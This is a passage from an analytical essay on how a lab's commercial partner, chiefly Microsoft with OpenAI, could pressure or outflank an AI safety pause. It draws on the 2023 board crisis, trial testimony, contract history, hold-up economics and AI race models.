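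Reports also differ on the cost. According to GeekWire, Microsoft calculated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match salaries and the shares employees had been promised, and Nadella confirmed this in a deposition. The American Bazaar also reports that Nadella testified the estimate was Microsoft's, while Gulf News attributes it to "one of the co-founders", whom it doesn't name. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) instead reports that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion. The $25 billion is best read as Microsoft's own estimate. The $29 billion may have been the upper limit for the same plan, but Atkins's brief account doesn't make this clear.

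Divided among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each. The total is nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI over the previous four years.

Nadella testified that he feared a mass exit and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's AI company, or starting a new one. He did not describe the plan as a way to control OpenAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In his deposition he said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been to lose them to competitors. He also denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, as Atkins reports.

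These are the words of a defendant, but they fit Microsoft's interests. Microsoft had invested in a lab that would be worth little without its people. According to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony, Smith had sent Microsoft's board a memo in January 2023 projecting a $92 billion return on the investment. Microsoft would have had to give up much of that return if it hired the team. Its first choice was surely for Altman to return and OpenAI to carry on as before.

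Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on who joined it. Nadella answered "None" when asked what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its suggestions, according to The American Bazaar. He objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Google and Amazon, and neither joined. But Altman went ahead with Summers after Smith had called that choice "too risky". The text messages show Altman consulting Microsoft and usually listening, which he had good reason to do because Microsoft's job offer was part of his leverage.

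### How the offer worked on the directors

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us", according to Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. She said that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, and that this gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

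Her testimony describes a threat from the staff, whereas in the bargaining models the partner itself threatens to leave. Microsoft gave the lab's employees an outside option, and they used it against the board. The staff's threat to leave and Microsoft's offer to hire them also supported each other. Microsoft was better off with OpenAI intact, so it would want to hire the staff only if they were leaving anyway. The staff could leave as a group much more easily if Microsoft would hire them all.

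Toner has an obvious interest in putting some of the blame on Microsoft. The offer also can't fully explain the revolt, because several senior researchers had resigned by Friday night, and many others were promising to follow, two days before Nadella publicly offered to hire anyone. Altman and Brockman could probably have raised money for their own company, which Nadella said he wanted to prevent. Employees could have revolted without Microsoft, and they might have succeeded. But it would have been harder for them, because they would have had to choose among several employers without knowing where their colleagues were going or who would replace their shares.

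The offer also changed what would happen if the board held out. Without it, the staff would probably have scattered among rivals and start-ups, and much of OpenAI's work would have stalled for a time. The offer meant that most of them could instead have continued together on Microsoft's computers, with no nonprofit board above them. A director who preferred a scattered team to Altman's return, but preferred his return to the whole team joining Microsoft, would have held out before the offer and given in after it.

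Toner may have reasoned this way. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying it would contradict its mission. He remembered Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. A board that believes this is hard to threaten with the company's collapse, but the threat carries more weight if the work would continue anyway.

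Sutskever needed less persuading. Asked in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* whether he had thought OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission, he said the answer at that point was "definitely" no. The warning that OpenAI might be destroyed could therefore move him, wherever the staff ended up. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian local news site, reports that he told the court he had reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and that he called it "a Hail Mary". Microsoft's offer therefore probably mattered more to some directors than to others.

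Not everyone who signed the letter wanted to join Microsoft. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many employees had disliked the idea of working there and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Signing carried little risk, because the letter said only that signers might leave, and they had reason to hope the board would give in first.

That doesn't make the threat empty. The directors had to judge what the staff would do if the board held firm, not what they would have liked to do. More than 700 of 770 employees had signed, or about 91 percent. In the formula above, with *a* at 10, an employee who expected 91 percent of the team to move would follow unless the old job was better by more than about 8. A few people might have disliked Microsoft that much. For most, an OpenAI with a tenth of its staff, no Altman and no share sale would have been a poor place to stay.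 But this assumes that employees expected 91 percent to move. If many signatories were bluffing and suspected the others of bluffing too, far fewer would have moved, and nobody can now find out whether that was the case.

### What the directors were defending

None of the accounts of the dismissal describes a decision to delay a model. Toner testified that there was no single cause, and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight. Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

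Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra. One section of the memo concerned what Altman had told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo and the company's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. This is the closest the evidence comes to a dispute over holding a model back, but it is weak. Sutskever relied on what Murati had told him, and he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had supported or opposed the review.

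The directors also had little control over releases before the crisis. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that OpenAI did not tell them before launching ChatGPT in November 2022, and that they learned of it from screenshots on social media. Altman described the release as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Even on his account, the directors did not know the launch date, so they could hardly have ordered a delay.

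The board's appointment of Shear to run OpenAI links the episode more closely to a slowdown. In September 2023 he had written on X that he favoured slowing AI development down without stopping it, and that if the current speed was a 10, he wanted to aim for a 1 or a 2. But on taking the job he wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have accepted without their support for commercialising OpenAI's models. He held the post for about three days and announced no change of pace. There is no good evidence that the staff or Microsoft acted because they feared he would slow the company down.

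In November 2023, a board with a safety mission therefore lost its authority over a lab, though nobody had promised to wait. Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella also told the court he "didn't think the challenge was safety" when he proposed candidates for the new board. The case still bears on slowdowns because of how the board lost. It had the legal power to choose the chief executive. A board that ordered a pause would rely on the same power over the same staff, and Microsoft could have made them the same offer.

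A pause might have gone differently from Altman's firing. The directors surprised the staff and gave almost no explanation. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Researchers who understood and shared the reasons for a pause would have had less cause to leave, and if Altman had ordered it himself, there would have been no popular leader for them to follow. A partner can absorb a team only if the team is willing, so a pause that the staff support is fairly safe from this kind of pressure. The partner could still build its own model or buy one from another lab.

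The directors also failed to see the revolt coming. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* could only speculate that OpenAI's board had misjudged its employees and Microsoft. Sutskever's testimony supports this for at least one director, the one who worked at the company every day. He said he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". The board therefore made its decision and had to reverse it four days later, whereas the lab in the bargaining model softens its decision in advance.

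Later boards and investors know what happened to OpenAI's board. According to Fortune (2025), the dismissal alerted many investors to the possibility that the nonprofit's mission could conflict with their returns, and they have insisted to Altman that the nonprofit's board must not be able to put their money at risk again. If a lab's directors now avoid decisions that might set off another revolt, a partner's ability to hire the lab's staff is constraining them even without an offer, which outsiders would find very hard to observe.

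### Would it have been worth $25 billion to avoid a delay?

In November 2023 Microsoft faced the possible loss of OpenAI's whole team. A six-month pause would have threatened it with a much smaller loss. OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was $2 billion, so half a year of it came to about $1 billion. Even if a delay had cost Microsoft ten times that through its own products, the $10 billion loss would have been well below the $25 billion needed to take in the staff, and that figure excludes what Microsoft would have lost on its investment in OpenAI.

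The comparison is rough, because the $25 billion would have bought Microsoft full ownership of everything the team went on to make, instead of a share, as well as the six months. But it does suggest that Microsoft's threat to hire the team was more credible if OpenAI collapsed than if it only paused. A lab that announced a short delay and kept its staff could reasonably have doubted that its partner would spend $25 billion to avoid the delay.

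The price of absorbing the team also rises with the lab's success. At a valuation of $86 billion, $25 billion is 29 percent of the company. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, as Ortutay and O'Brien report, and 29 percent of that is almost $250 billion. Revenue had also grown, to more than $20 billion in 2025, so a delay would cost the partner more. Still, very few companies could pay such a sum to hire a supplier's staff, and their shareholders would ask why they hadn't waited.

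A partner can spend less by hiring only some of a lab's staff, since a few dozen researchers may have most of the knowledge it needs. Technology companies have done this several times since 2024 through licence-and-hire deals. They published few of the terms, so the sums below come from press reports.

| Deal | Date | Reported sum | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Two of the founders and most of about 70 staff |
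| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | The two founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff |

Inflection is the closest match to a lab with a powerful partner. It trained its own models, and Microsoft was among the investors who put $1.3 billion into it in June 2023. Nine months later Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $620 million for a licence and another $30 million for agreeing not to sue over the hiring. Inflection survived and began selling AI services to businesses, but it no longer competed at the frontier.

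The other three fit less well. Character.AI made chatbots that play characters, and its founders had worked at Google. Windsurf made a coding tool, and OpenAI's deal to buy it for around $3 billion had fallen through. Groq designs chips and had no AI model to delay, though the price of Nvidia's deal shows how much a large company will pay for a team and a licence.

These deals show that absorbing a team is practical and tends to begin with the people at the top. In the first three, the chief executive was among those who left. None of the companies had announced a slowdown, so the deals don't show that a partner would use this method to defeat one. But a promise to slow down usually comes from the chief executive, who may be the first person the partner calls. If the team accepts an attractive offer, the partner doesn't need to threaten anybody, and the promise binds only a company that can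 no longer build the model.

Competition authorities have examined this kind of deal, with the clearest findings in the Inflection case. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that hiring a team together with its know-how could count as a merger, but cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had very few British users and was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also regarded the deal as equivalent to a merger. It dropped the case after the member states that had referred it withdrew their requests because of a court ruling. Germany's Federal Cartel Office took a similar view of the hiring but found that it could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

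Taking a leading lab's staff would be much harder to defend under the British reasoning than taking Inflection's. The same authority also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over the lab since 2019 but did not control it. Hiring 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees would have put that conclusion in doubt. The main advantage of threatening to hire a lab's staff is speed, so a long review would weaken the threat, at least if the lab could hold out until the review began. OpenAI's board held out for only two days after Nadella's public offer.

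## Contracts, computing power and building in house

A partner that can't win over a lab's staff can train its own model. That takes years, so in a six-month pause the partner can use only what it already has: models it may legally run, chips, and researchers who are already at work. Contracts that the two companies signed long before the pause determine much of what the partner has. Economists have studied such contracts since the 1970s because a company that invests for the sake of one customer or supplier comes to depend on it, and the other side can then demand better terms.

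### A press that only one publisher needs

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard account of *hold-up*. In its example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the other $4,000 pays for the machine. The next-best publisher would offer only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can hold up the owner by cutting the payment to just over $3,500. The owner will accept, since that still covers the running costs and nobody else offers more, but will lose almost $2,000 a day on the investment. An owner who foresees this will refuse to install the press without protection, such as a long contract or a merger with the publisher.

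Microsoft and OpenAI were each vulnerable to the other. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, examined their partnership, as well as Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to the report, Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and designed it to train OpenAI's models. OpenAI had to move its systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Changes in OpenAI's public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months after the 2019 deal.

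Nadella said at the 2026 trial that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. He called the investment a "one-way door" and said that Microsoft was taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reports.

The chips and buildings were the safer part of that investment. One cloud company, which the FTC did not identify, noted that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner lab ran out of money. This is like the printing example if the next-best publisher would have paid nearly the full price. Microsoft could not as easily make up for the years its own researchers went without those chips.

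Nadella testified that he therefore wanted access to the technology that came out of the partnership. This is a normal protection against hold-up, but it also affects a slowdown. The partner is left waiting for a model whether the lab stalls to get more money or to finish its safety tests, and if it has the right to carry on without the lab, it can use that right in either case. Even a partner that has never thought about safety pauses will want such a right, and its lawyers will usually ask for it.

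### Who controls the model in a dispute

No contract covers every situation. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, treated ownership of an asset as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If talks break down, the owner can use the asset elsewhere, which strengthens the owner's bargaining position and so gives the owner more reason to invest. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to groups of people who need the same asset. A worker who can do little without a machine depends on whoever controls it. AI researchers depend on data centres in this way, which helps explain why Microsoft's 2023 hiring offer mattered.

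In an invented example of the effect on investment, a lab can put effort *i* into improving a model, at a cost to itself of *i*². The lab and its partner would then earn 60 + 8*i* together. Their total after costs is largest when *i* is 4.

Suppose the lab controls the model. If talks fail, the lab earns 20 + 4*i* alone and the partner earns nothing. Nash's formula then gives the lab a share of 40 + 6*i*, and it chooses an effort of 3. If the partner controls the model and talks fail, the partner earns 50 alone and the lab earns nothing. The lab's share under the formula is then 5 + 4*i*, and it chooses an effort of 2. The lab works harder when it controls the model, as Grossman, Hart and Moore predicted.

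De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers?*, and Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, showed that this can reverse. Grossman, Hart and Moore had treated each side's alternative as a disagreement point. If it is an outside option instead, the outside option principle applies, and a lab that controls the model gains nothing from its alternative, because 20 + 4*i* is always less than half of the joint earnings. The lab receives half, 30 + 4*i*, and chooses an effort of 2. If the partner controls the model, its option of 50 is binding, so the lab pays it 50, keeps 10 + 8*i*, and chooses an effort of 4.

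| Who controls the model | Lab's effort if alternatives are disagreement points | Lab's effort if alternatives are outside options |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 3 | 2 |
| Partner | 2 | 4 |

These theories treat more effort as good because the investment affects nobody outside the deal. But effort spent on finishing a more dangerous model sooner can harm outsiders. In the earlier example, a binding option cut the lab's delay from 10 months to 5 for the same reason: the lab then bore the whole cost of waiting. A lab may speed up without any threat from the partner because speed is now more profitable.

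A licence and an in-house research programme can therefore have different effects on a pause. A licence that lets the partner keep selling the lab's existing models throughout a dispute improves the partner's disagreement point. That costs the lab money, but in the simple model it doesn't shorten the delay. If the partner's own research programme would let it leave and finish a successor by itself, it has an outside option, which shortens the delay if it is good enough. The distinction is less clear in practice when the licence also lets the partner build on the lab's models.

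### A customer that can make the product itself

Katz (1987) analysed the in-house threat in *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination in Intermediate Good Markets*. A chain of shops buys from a single supplier and competes with small local shops. By paying a fixed cost, the chain could make the product itself. It can spread this cost over many shops, so its threat is credible where a local shop's would not be, and the supplier may have to offer it a price just low enough to stop it from building. Leaving aside the competition between shops, the customer gains by building when

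(w − c)q > F

Here *w* is the supplier's price, *c* is what a unit would cost the customer to make, *q* is the quantity and *F* is the fixed cost. Suppose a large cloud company would have to spend $5 billion a year on research to develop its own models, and it pays its lab $8 billion a year more than it would cost to run equivalent ones. The lab has to cut the company's bill by $3 billion a year to keep it as a customer. A customer that pays only $1 billion over cost can't credibly threaten to build its own models, because the research would cost more than it saved.

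Katz's chain can get its discount without building anything. A partner facing a pause has a harder task, because it has to spend the money on an in-house model in advance. Once the money is spent, the fixed cost no longer counts against using that model, so the partner's threat to use it becomes more credible.

Apple did replace Imagination Technologies, the British company that designed the graphics processors for Apple's phones. On 3 April 2017 Imagination announced that Apple intended to stop using its designs in new products within 15 months to two years. Apple had paid it £60.7 million in the year to April 2016, about half of its revenue. Imagination's shares lost more than 60 percent of their value that day, although the royalties had more than a year left to run. In September Apple introduced phones with a graphics processor it had designed itself, and Imagination agreed to be sold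 to the investment firm Canyon Bridge for £550 million.

Apple said it wanted technology that would set its products apart. Saving money on royalties can't have been its main reason for the break, because it spent about $10 billion on research and development in its 2016 financial year, more than a hundred times what it paid Imagination. The two companies signed a new licence agreement in January 2020, so the break was not final.

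Imagination had not asked Apple to wait, so the case is only an analogy for a pause. But it suggests that a supplier can lose most of its market value well before a replacement exists, and such a loss would hurt a lab that needs new investment every year sooner than it hurt Imagination. OpenAI depends less on a single customer because it sells ChatGPT directly to the public.

### What Microsoft could have kept if OpenAI had stopped

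Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI changed a great deal between 2019 and 2026. Many terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| | 2019 to 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive commercial rights, due to end at AGI | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
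| Microsoft building AGI alone | Barred, with a limit on model size | Allowed, with a computing limit if it used OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Yes | Until an expert panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2019, up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The 2023 agreement also allowed it to place 20 engineers inside OpenAI over the first three years. According to Luciano-Adams, Nadella acknowledged in court that this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee. If OpenAI had stopped training in 2024, Microsoft could have kept selling the existing models, and some of its own staff would have known how OpenAI built them.

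A few days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". But Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that its contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and limited how large a model it could train. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the ban was to last until 2030.

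The two accounts are compatible if Nadella was thinking of a collapse, since OpenAI could have enforced the ban during a pause but not after it had ceased to exist. In a pause, Microsoft would have had the current models but no right to train a much stronger successor. Until October 2025, this ban probably did more than any other term to stop Microsoft's own researchers from undercutting a slowdown at OpenAI. OpenAI may well have wanted it to keep a licensee from becoming a commercial rival. The ban would not have stopped Microsoft from buying another lab's model.

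The AGI clause could have given further protection. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI, which might be when OpenAI had most reason to be careful, and Microsoft would then have had no licence to carry on with. But it was hard to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over seven years. By 2023 the two companies had privately agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI didn't need to have earned the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method for working out whether it could, according to The Decoder. This gave Microsoft a say in whether its own rights expired.

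Musk's lawyer told the court that the 2023 agreement had already extended Microsoft's access to cover AGI. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's October 2025 announcement that its rights "now include models post-AGI" (Microsoft, 2025). The lawyer may have meant access to the technology without the right to sell it.

The October 2025 agreement changed Microsoft's position more than any other by allowing it to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to stay within a limit on computing power, but the limit was well above what the leading models of the time had required. An OpenAI pause would no longer have stopped Microsoft, which could have kept selling OpenAI's models, trained them further within the limit, or trained a model of its own design with no limit.

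Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Under the announcement, these methods include models intended only for internal use or research. OpenAI could therefore have withheld a trained model from the public and still owed Microsoft some form of access to it. The announcement does not specify what Microsoft could do with such a model, and a right to study it would be far less useful than a right to sell it.

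OpenAI gave up the ban because it wanted Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. Microsoft had held approval rights over major changes to OpenAI's structure since 2019, when it supplied 85 percent of the limited partners' money. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft executive testified that these rights covered the 2025 conversion. During the talks, Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed and its licence extended beyond 2030. It got the extension and the freedom to build, and it supported the conversion.

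This looks like hold-up, with Microsoft using a veto from 2019 to improve its terms in 2025. But OpenAI also gained from the deal. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI could develop some products with other companies. Ordinary bargaining also produces deals in which both sides give something up, so the outcome alone can't show how hard Microsoft pushed.

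On 27 April 2026 the companies revised the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032, and that OpenAI could serve customers on any cloud. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The announcement does not mention Microsoft's freedom to build alone, which it won in October and presumably still has.

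Under the revised payment terms, a short pause by OpenAI costs Microsoft somewhat less. The Information reported that OpenAI's payments are capped at a total of $38 billion, according to GeekWire. OpenAI still pays 20 percent of its revenue, so it would reach the cap after earning $190 billion. If the count began in April 2026, OpenAI would have to earn an average of about $41 billion a year to reach the cap by the end of 2030. If it earns more than this, a six-month pause only delays Microsoft's money, but if it earns less, Microsoft loses 20 cents for every dollar of revenue that OpenAI loses to the pause.

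Microsoft also owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $230 billion at the valuation of $852 billion. If Microsoft left for good and this reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose $23 billion on its shares. That gives it a strong reason to tolerate a short delay, but a weaker reason to tolerate a long one, which would also reduce the value of the shares.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computing power fell over the same period. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but by April 2026 it could use other clouds for all its products. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI had also arranged to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft could no longer stop OpenAI's work just by cutting off its servers, a danger Altman had once described. Between 2019 and 2026, Microsoft became free to replace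 OpenAI but lost much of its power to halt OpenAI's work. The outside option principle would predict more pressure on a pause from the first change, while the second left OpenAI better able to withstand a dispute.

### Microsoft's own models

Bill Gates argued in 2019 that Microsoft should build its own AI instead of making such a large bet on OpenAI. Nadella and Kevin Scott chose OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. According to GeekWire, Nadella warned colleagues in an April 2022 email, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, that OpenAI might outgrow Microsoft just as Microsoft had outgrown IBM. Microsoft was still a small company in the 1980s when it supplied the operating system for IBM's personal computer.

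Microsoft began to act on this worry at scale only later. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman and much of Inflection's staff, but the ban on AGI research and the limit on model size still applied. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. In November 2025, nine days after the new agreement, he announced a team to build "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. The team included researchers Microsoft had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Suleyman said Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to self-sufficiency.

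At its Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft presented seven models of its own, including its first reasoning model and others for images, voice and transcription. In July it began using them in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for some features in its apps, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft chose its own models where they cost less or where customers needed their data to stay in a particular region. It had been testing the transcription model in Teams and Copilot, its AI assistant, and adding the image model to PowerPoint and Bing.

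OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic. That suggests how Microsoft's models compare with theirs, because Microsoft has strong financial reasons to use its own wherever they are good enough. Traffic is an imperfect measure of quality, since a company may lack the chips to serve its own model to everyone or may have promised customers a particular supplier. Still, a company with a model equal to OpenAI's best would probably have moved more than a few features to it. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that in late August Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, was still describing self-sufficiency as a long-term mission.

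Transcription and image models can't replace a lab's most capable system. If OpenAI had paused for six months in the summer of 2026, Microsoft's best alternative would have been to buy more from Anthropic, which was already supplying Copilot. An in-house model would have mattered more in a pause of two or three years. OpenAI's existing models, which Microsoft may use through 2032, would have helped in the first months but become less useful as competitors' models improved.

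Microsoft's progress may also have depended on the partnership itself. One cloud company told the FTC that its partnerships would be a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another planned to train its models on the outputs of its partner's models. In a third set of documents, executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for both a lab and their own models. The FTC concealed the companies' names, so these remarks could come from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. They show that a lab can help build its own replacement by working closely with a partner, and that some partners have considered a replacement wasteful.

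### Partners that back several labs

By 2026 most of the large partners had money in more than one lab, or in a lab and models of their own.

| Partner | Investment in OpenAI | Investment in Anthropic | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $13 billion by 2023 | Up to $5 billion, announced November 2025 | MAI |
| Amazon | $50 billion planned | $8 billion by January 2025 | Nova |
| Google | None | $2.55 billion by January 2025 | Gemini |
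| Nvidia | $30 billion, announced February 2026 | Up to $10 billion, announced November 2025 | Nemotron |

A partner that also sells other labs' models loses less when one lab pauses. Suppose a cloud company earns $100 million a month from selling a lab's newest model. The lab delays its next model, and customers who account for $60 million of that switch to a second lab's model on the same cloud. If the margins are similar and the other customers stop buying, the cloud company loses $40 million a month instead of $100 million. If it owns a stake in the second lab, it recovers a little more.

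It's unclear whether the cloud company then puts more or less pressure on the first lab, because it has a good alternative but also less reason to object to the delay. It can also sell both labs' models at once without leaving the first lab, so its income from the second isn't strictly an outside option. The first lab still loses customers, but it loses them to a rival, and the cloud company only handles the sale. In this case, pressure from a partner's alternative is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition.

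If Microsoft could offer only one lab's model in Copilot, it would have to drop OpenAI to use Anthropic, so the threat to leave would be real. Microsoft instead uses several suppliers for the same product, which makes each easier to replace but also gives it less need to break with any of them completely.

A simultaneous pause by all the labs would hurt these partners more, because customers could not switch to another lab. A company with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore tolerate a pause by either one and resist a pause by both. But a rule that slowed both labs equally would spare it from paying for a race between two companies it partly owns. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so it loses sales if the industry as a whole buys less computing power, and has much less reason to care which lab is ahead.

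### Cost and supply as the simpler explanation

Microsoft may have built its alternatives for reasons unrelated to slowdowns. It invested in OpenAI partly because Scott had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Nadella's 2022 email was about the risk of losing the most valuable part of the business to a supplier. In 2024 Microsoft told investors that it lacked enough AI computing capacity to meet demand. The changes of July 2026 were about cost and the location of data. No executive worried that OpenAI would stop for safety reasons in any of the emails and testimony that journalists reported from the trial.

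The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* goes further and argues that Microsoft would have given up its exclusive licence only if it needed OpenAI less. That doesn't follow, because Microsoft may have sold its exclusivity for a good price. In the same revision it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and secured payments from OpenAI through 2030 whatever happened to the technology. Microsoft can also still use the models, since exclusivity only prevented others from selling them.

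The evidence for a commercial motive is much stronger, but the partner's alternatives could still affect a pause. A customer worried about supply wants protection against any interruption, whether from a chip shortage, a boardroom quarrel or a decision to test a model for longer. A lab deciding how long to wait has to consider what its partner could do, whatever the partner's motive for preparing.

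A partner's motive affects which models it builds. A company that wants to cut costs will train small models for common tasks, as Microsoft did for transcription, but these give it little protection if a lab delays its strongest model. A company that fears losing access to frontier models has to pay for very large training runs. Microsoft had started on both by 2026, but only the cheaper models had replaced its partners' work on any scale. Suleyman said that a "humanist" superintelligence would mean being cautious about abilities that were not ready for release. If he acts on this, Microsoft's own programme might stop for some of the same reasons as OpenAI's.

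There is also no direct evidence that OpenAI shortened a safety test or hurried a release because Microsoft was building its own models. The clearest sign of pressure on OpenAI's pace dates from 2022, when Microsoft had no comparable model. Mira Murati testified that the most-cited goal inside OpenAI that year was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told her it was important for keeping Microsoft's investment. Microsoft had influence then because OpenAI needed the next $10 billion from it.

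## The partner as an additional competitor

A partner that trains its own frontier models gains an outside option, but it also becomes another company that could cause the accident the lab wants to prevent. The lab might keep its promise in full and still make the world only slightly safer, because the partner keeps training models. The safety gained from a delay depends on how many other developers there are and how they react to the delay.

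Researchers have modelled AI races for more than a decade, but in their models the developers are independent of one another. A partner funds, supplies or buys from the lab it competes with, so applying these models to partners is an inference.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an early model, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Each of *n* teams has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ* and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and disaster is more likely the less safety the winner kept. A team also suffers a loss *e*, between 0 and 1, if someone else succeeds first. When no team knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is

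1 − μ/(en)

provided that *μ* is below *en*. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, this is 50 percent for two teams and 67 percent for three. Extra teams can also reduce the danger, if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

These teams choose their safety once, so nobody can respond to a rival that waits. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add a limit on resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. They find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They also find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. This fits a cloud company quite well, because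 the chips for its own model may come from the data centres that serve the lab.

### A prize for one lab and a risk to all of them

Gan models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. The lab uses a constant share for research on stronger models, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. Slower research lets safety knowledge build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it also keeps labs at each dangerous level for more months. In the main scenario the first effect is stronger, so slower development is safer.

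A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab hoped to earn. The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A lab that arrives one year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and the month must reduce it by at least

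Nr + κ(N − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *Nr* is 0.75 percent and the rest is 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. The discount rate is multiplied by three because each lab considers only a third of the danger its speed adds. The larger part comes from the prize, since a lab that waits improves its rivals' chances of winning it.

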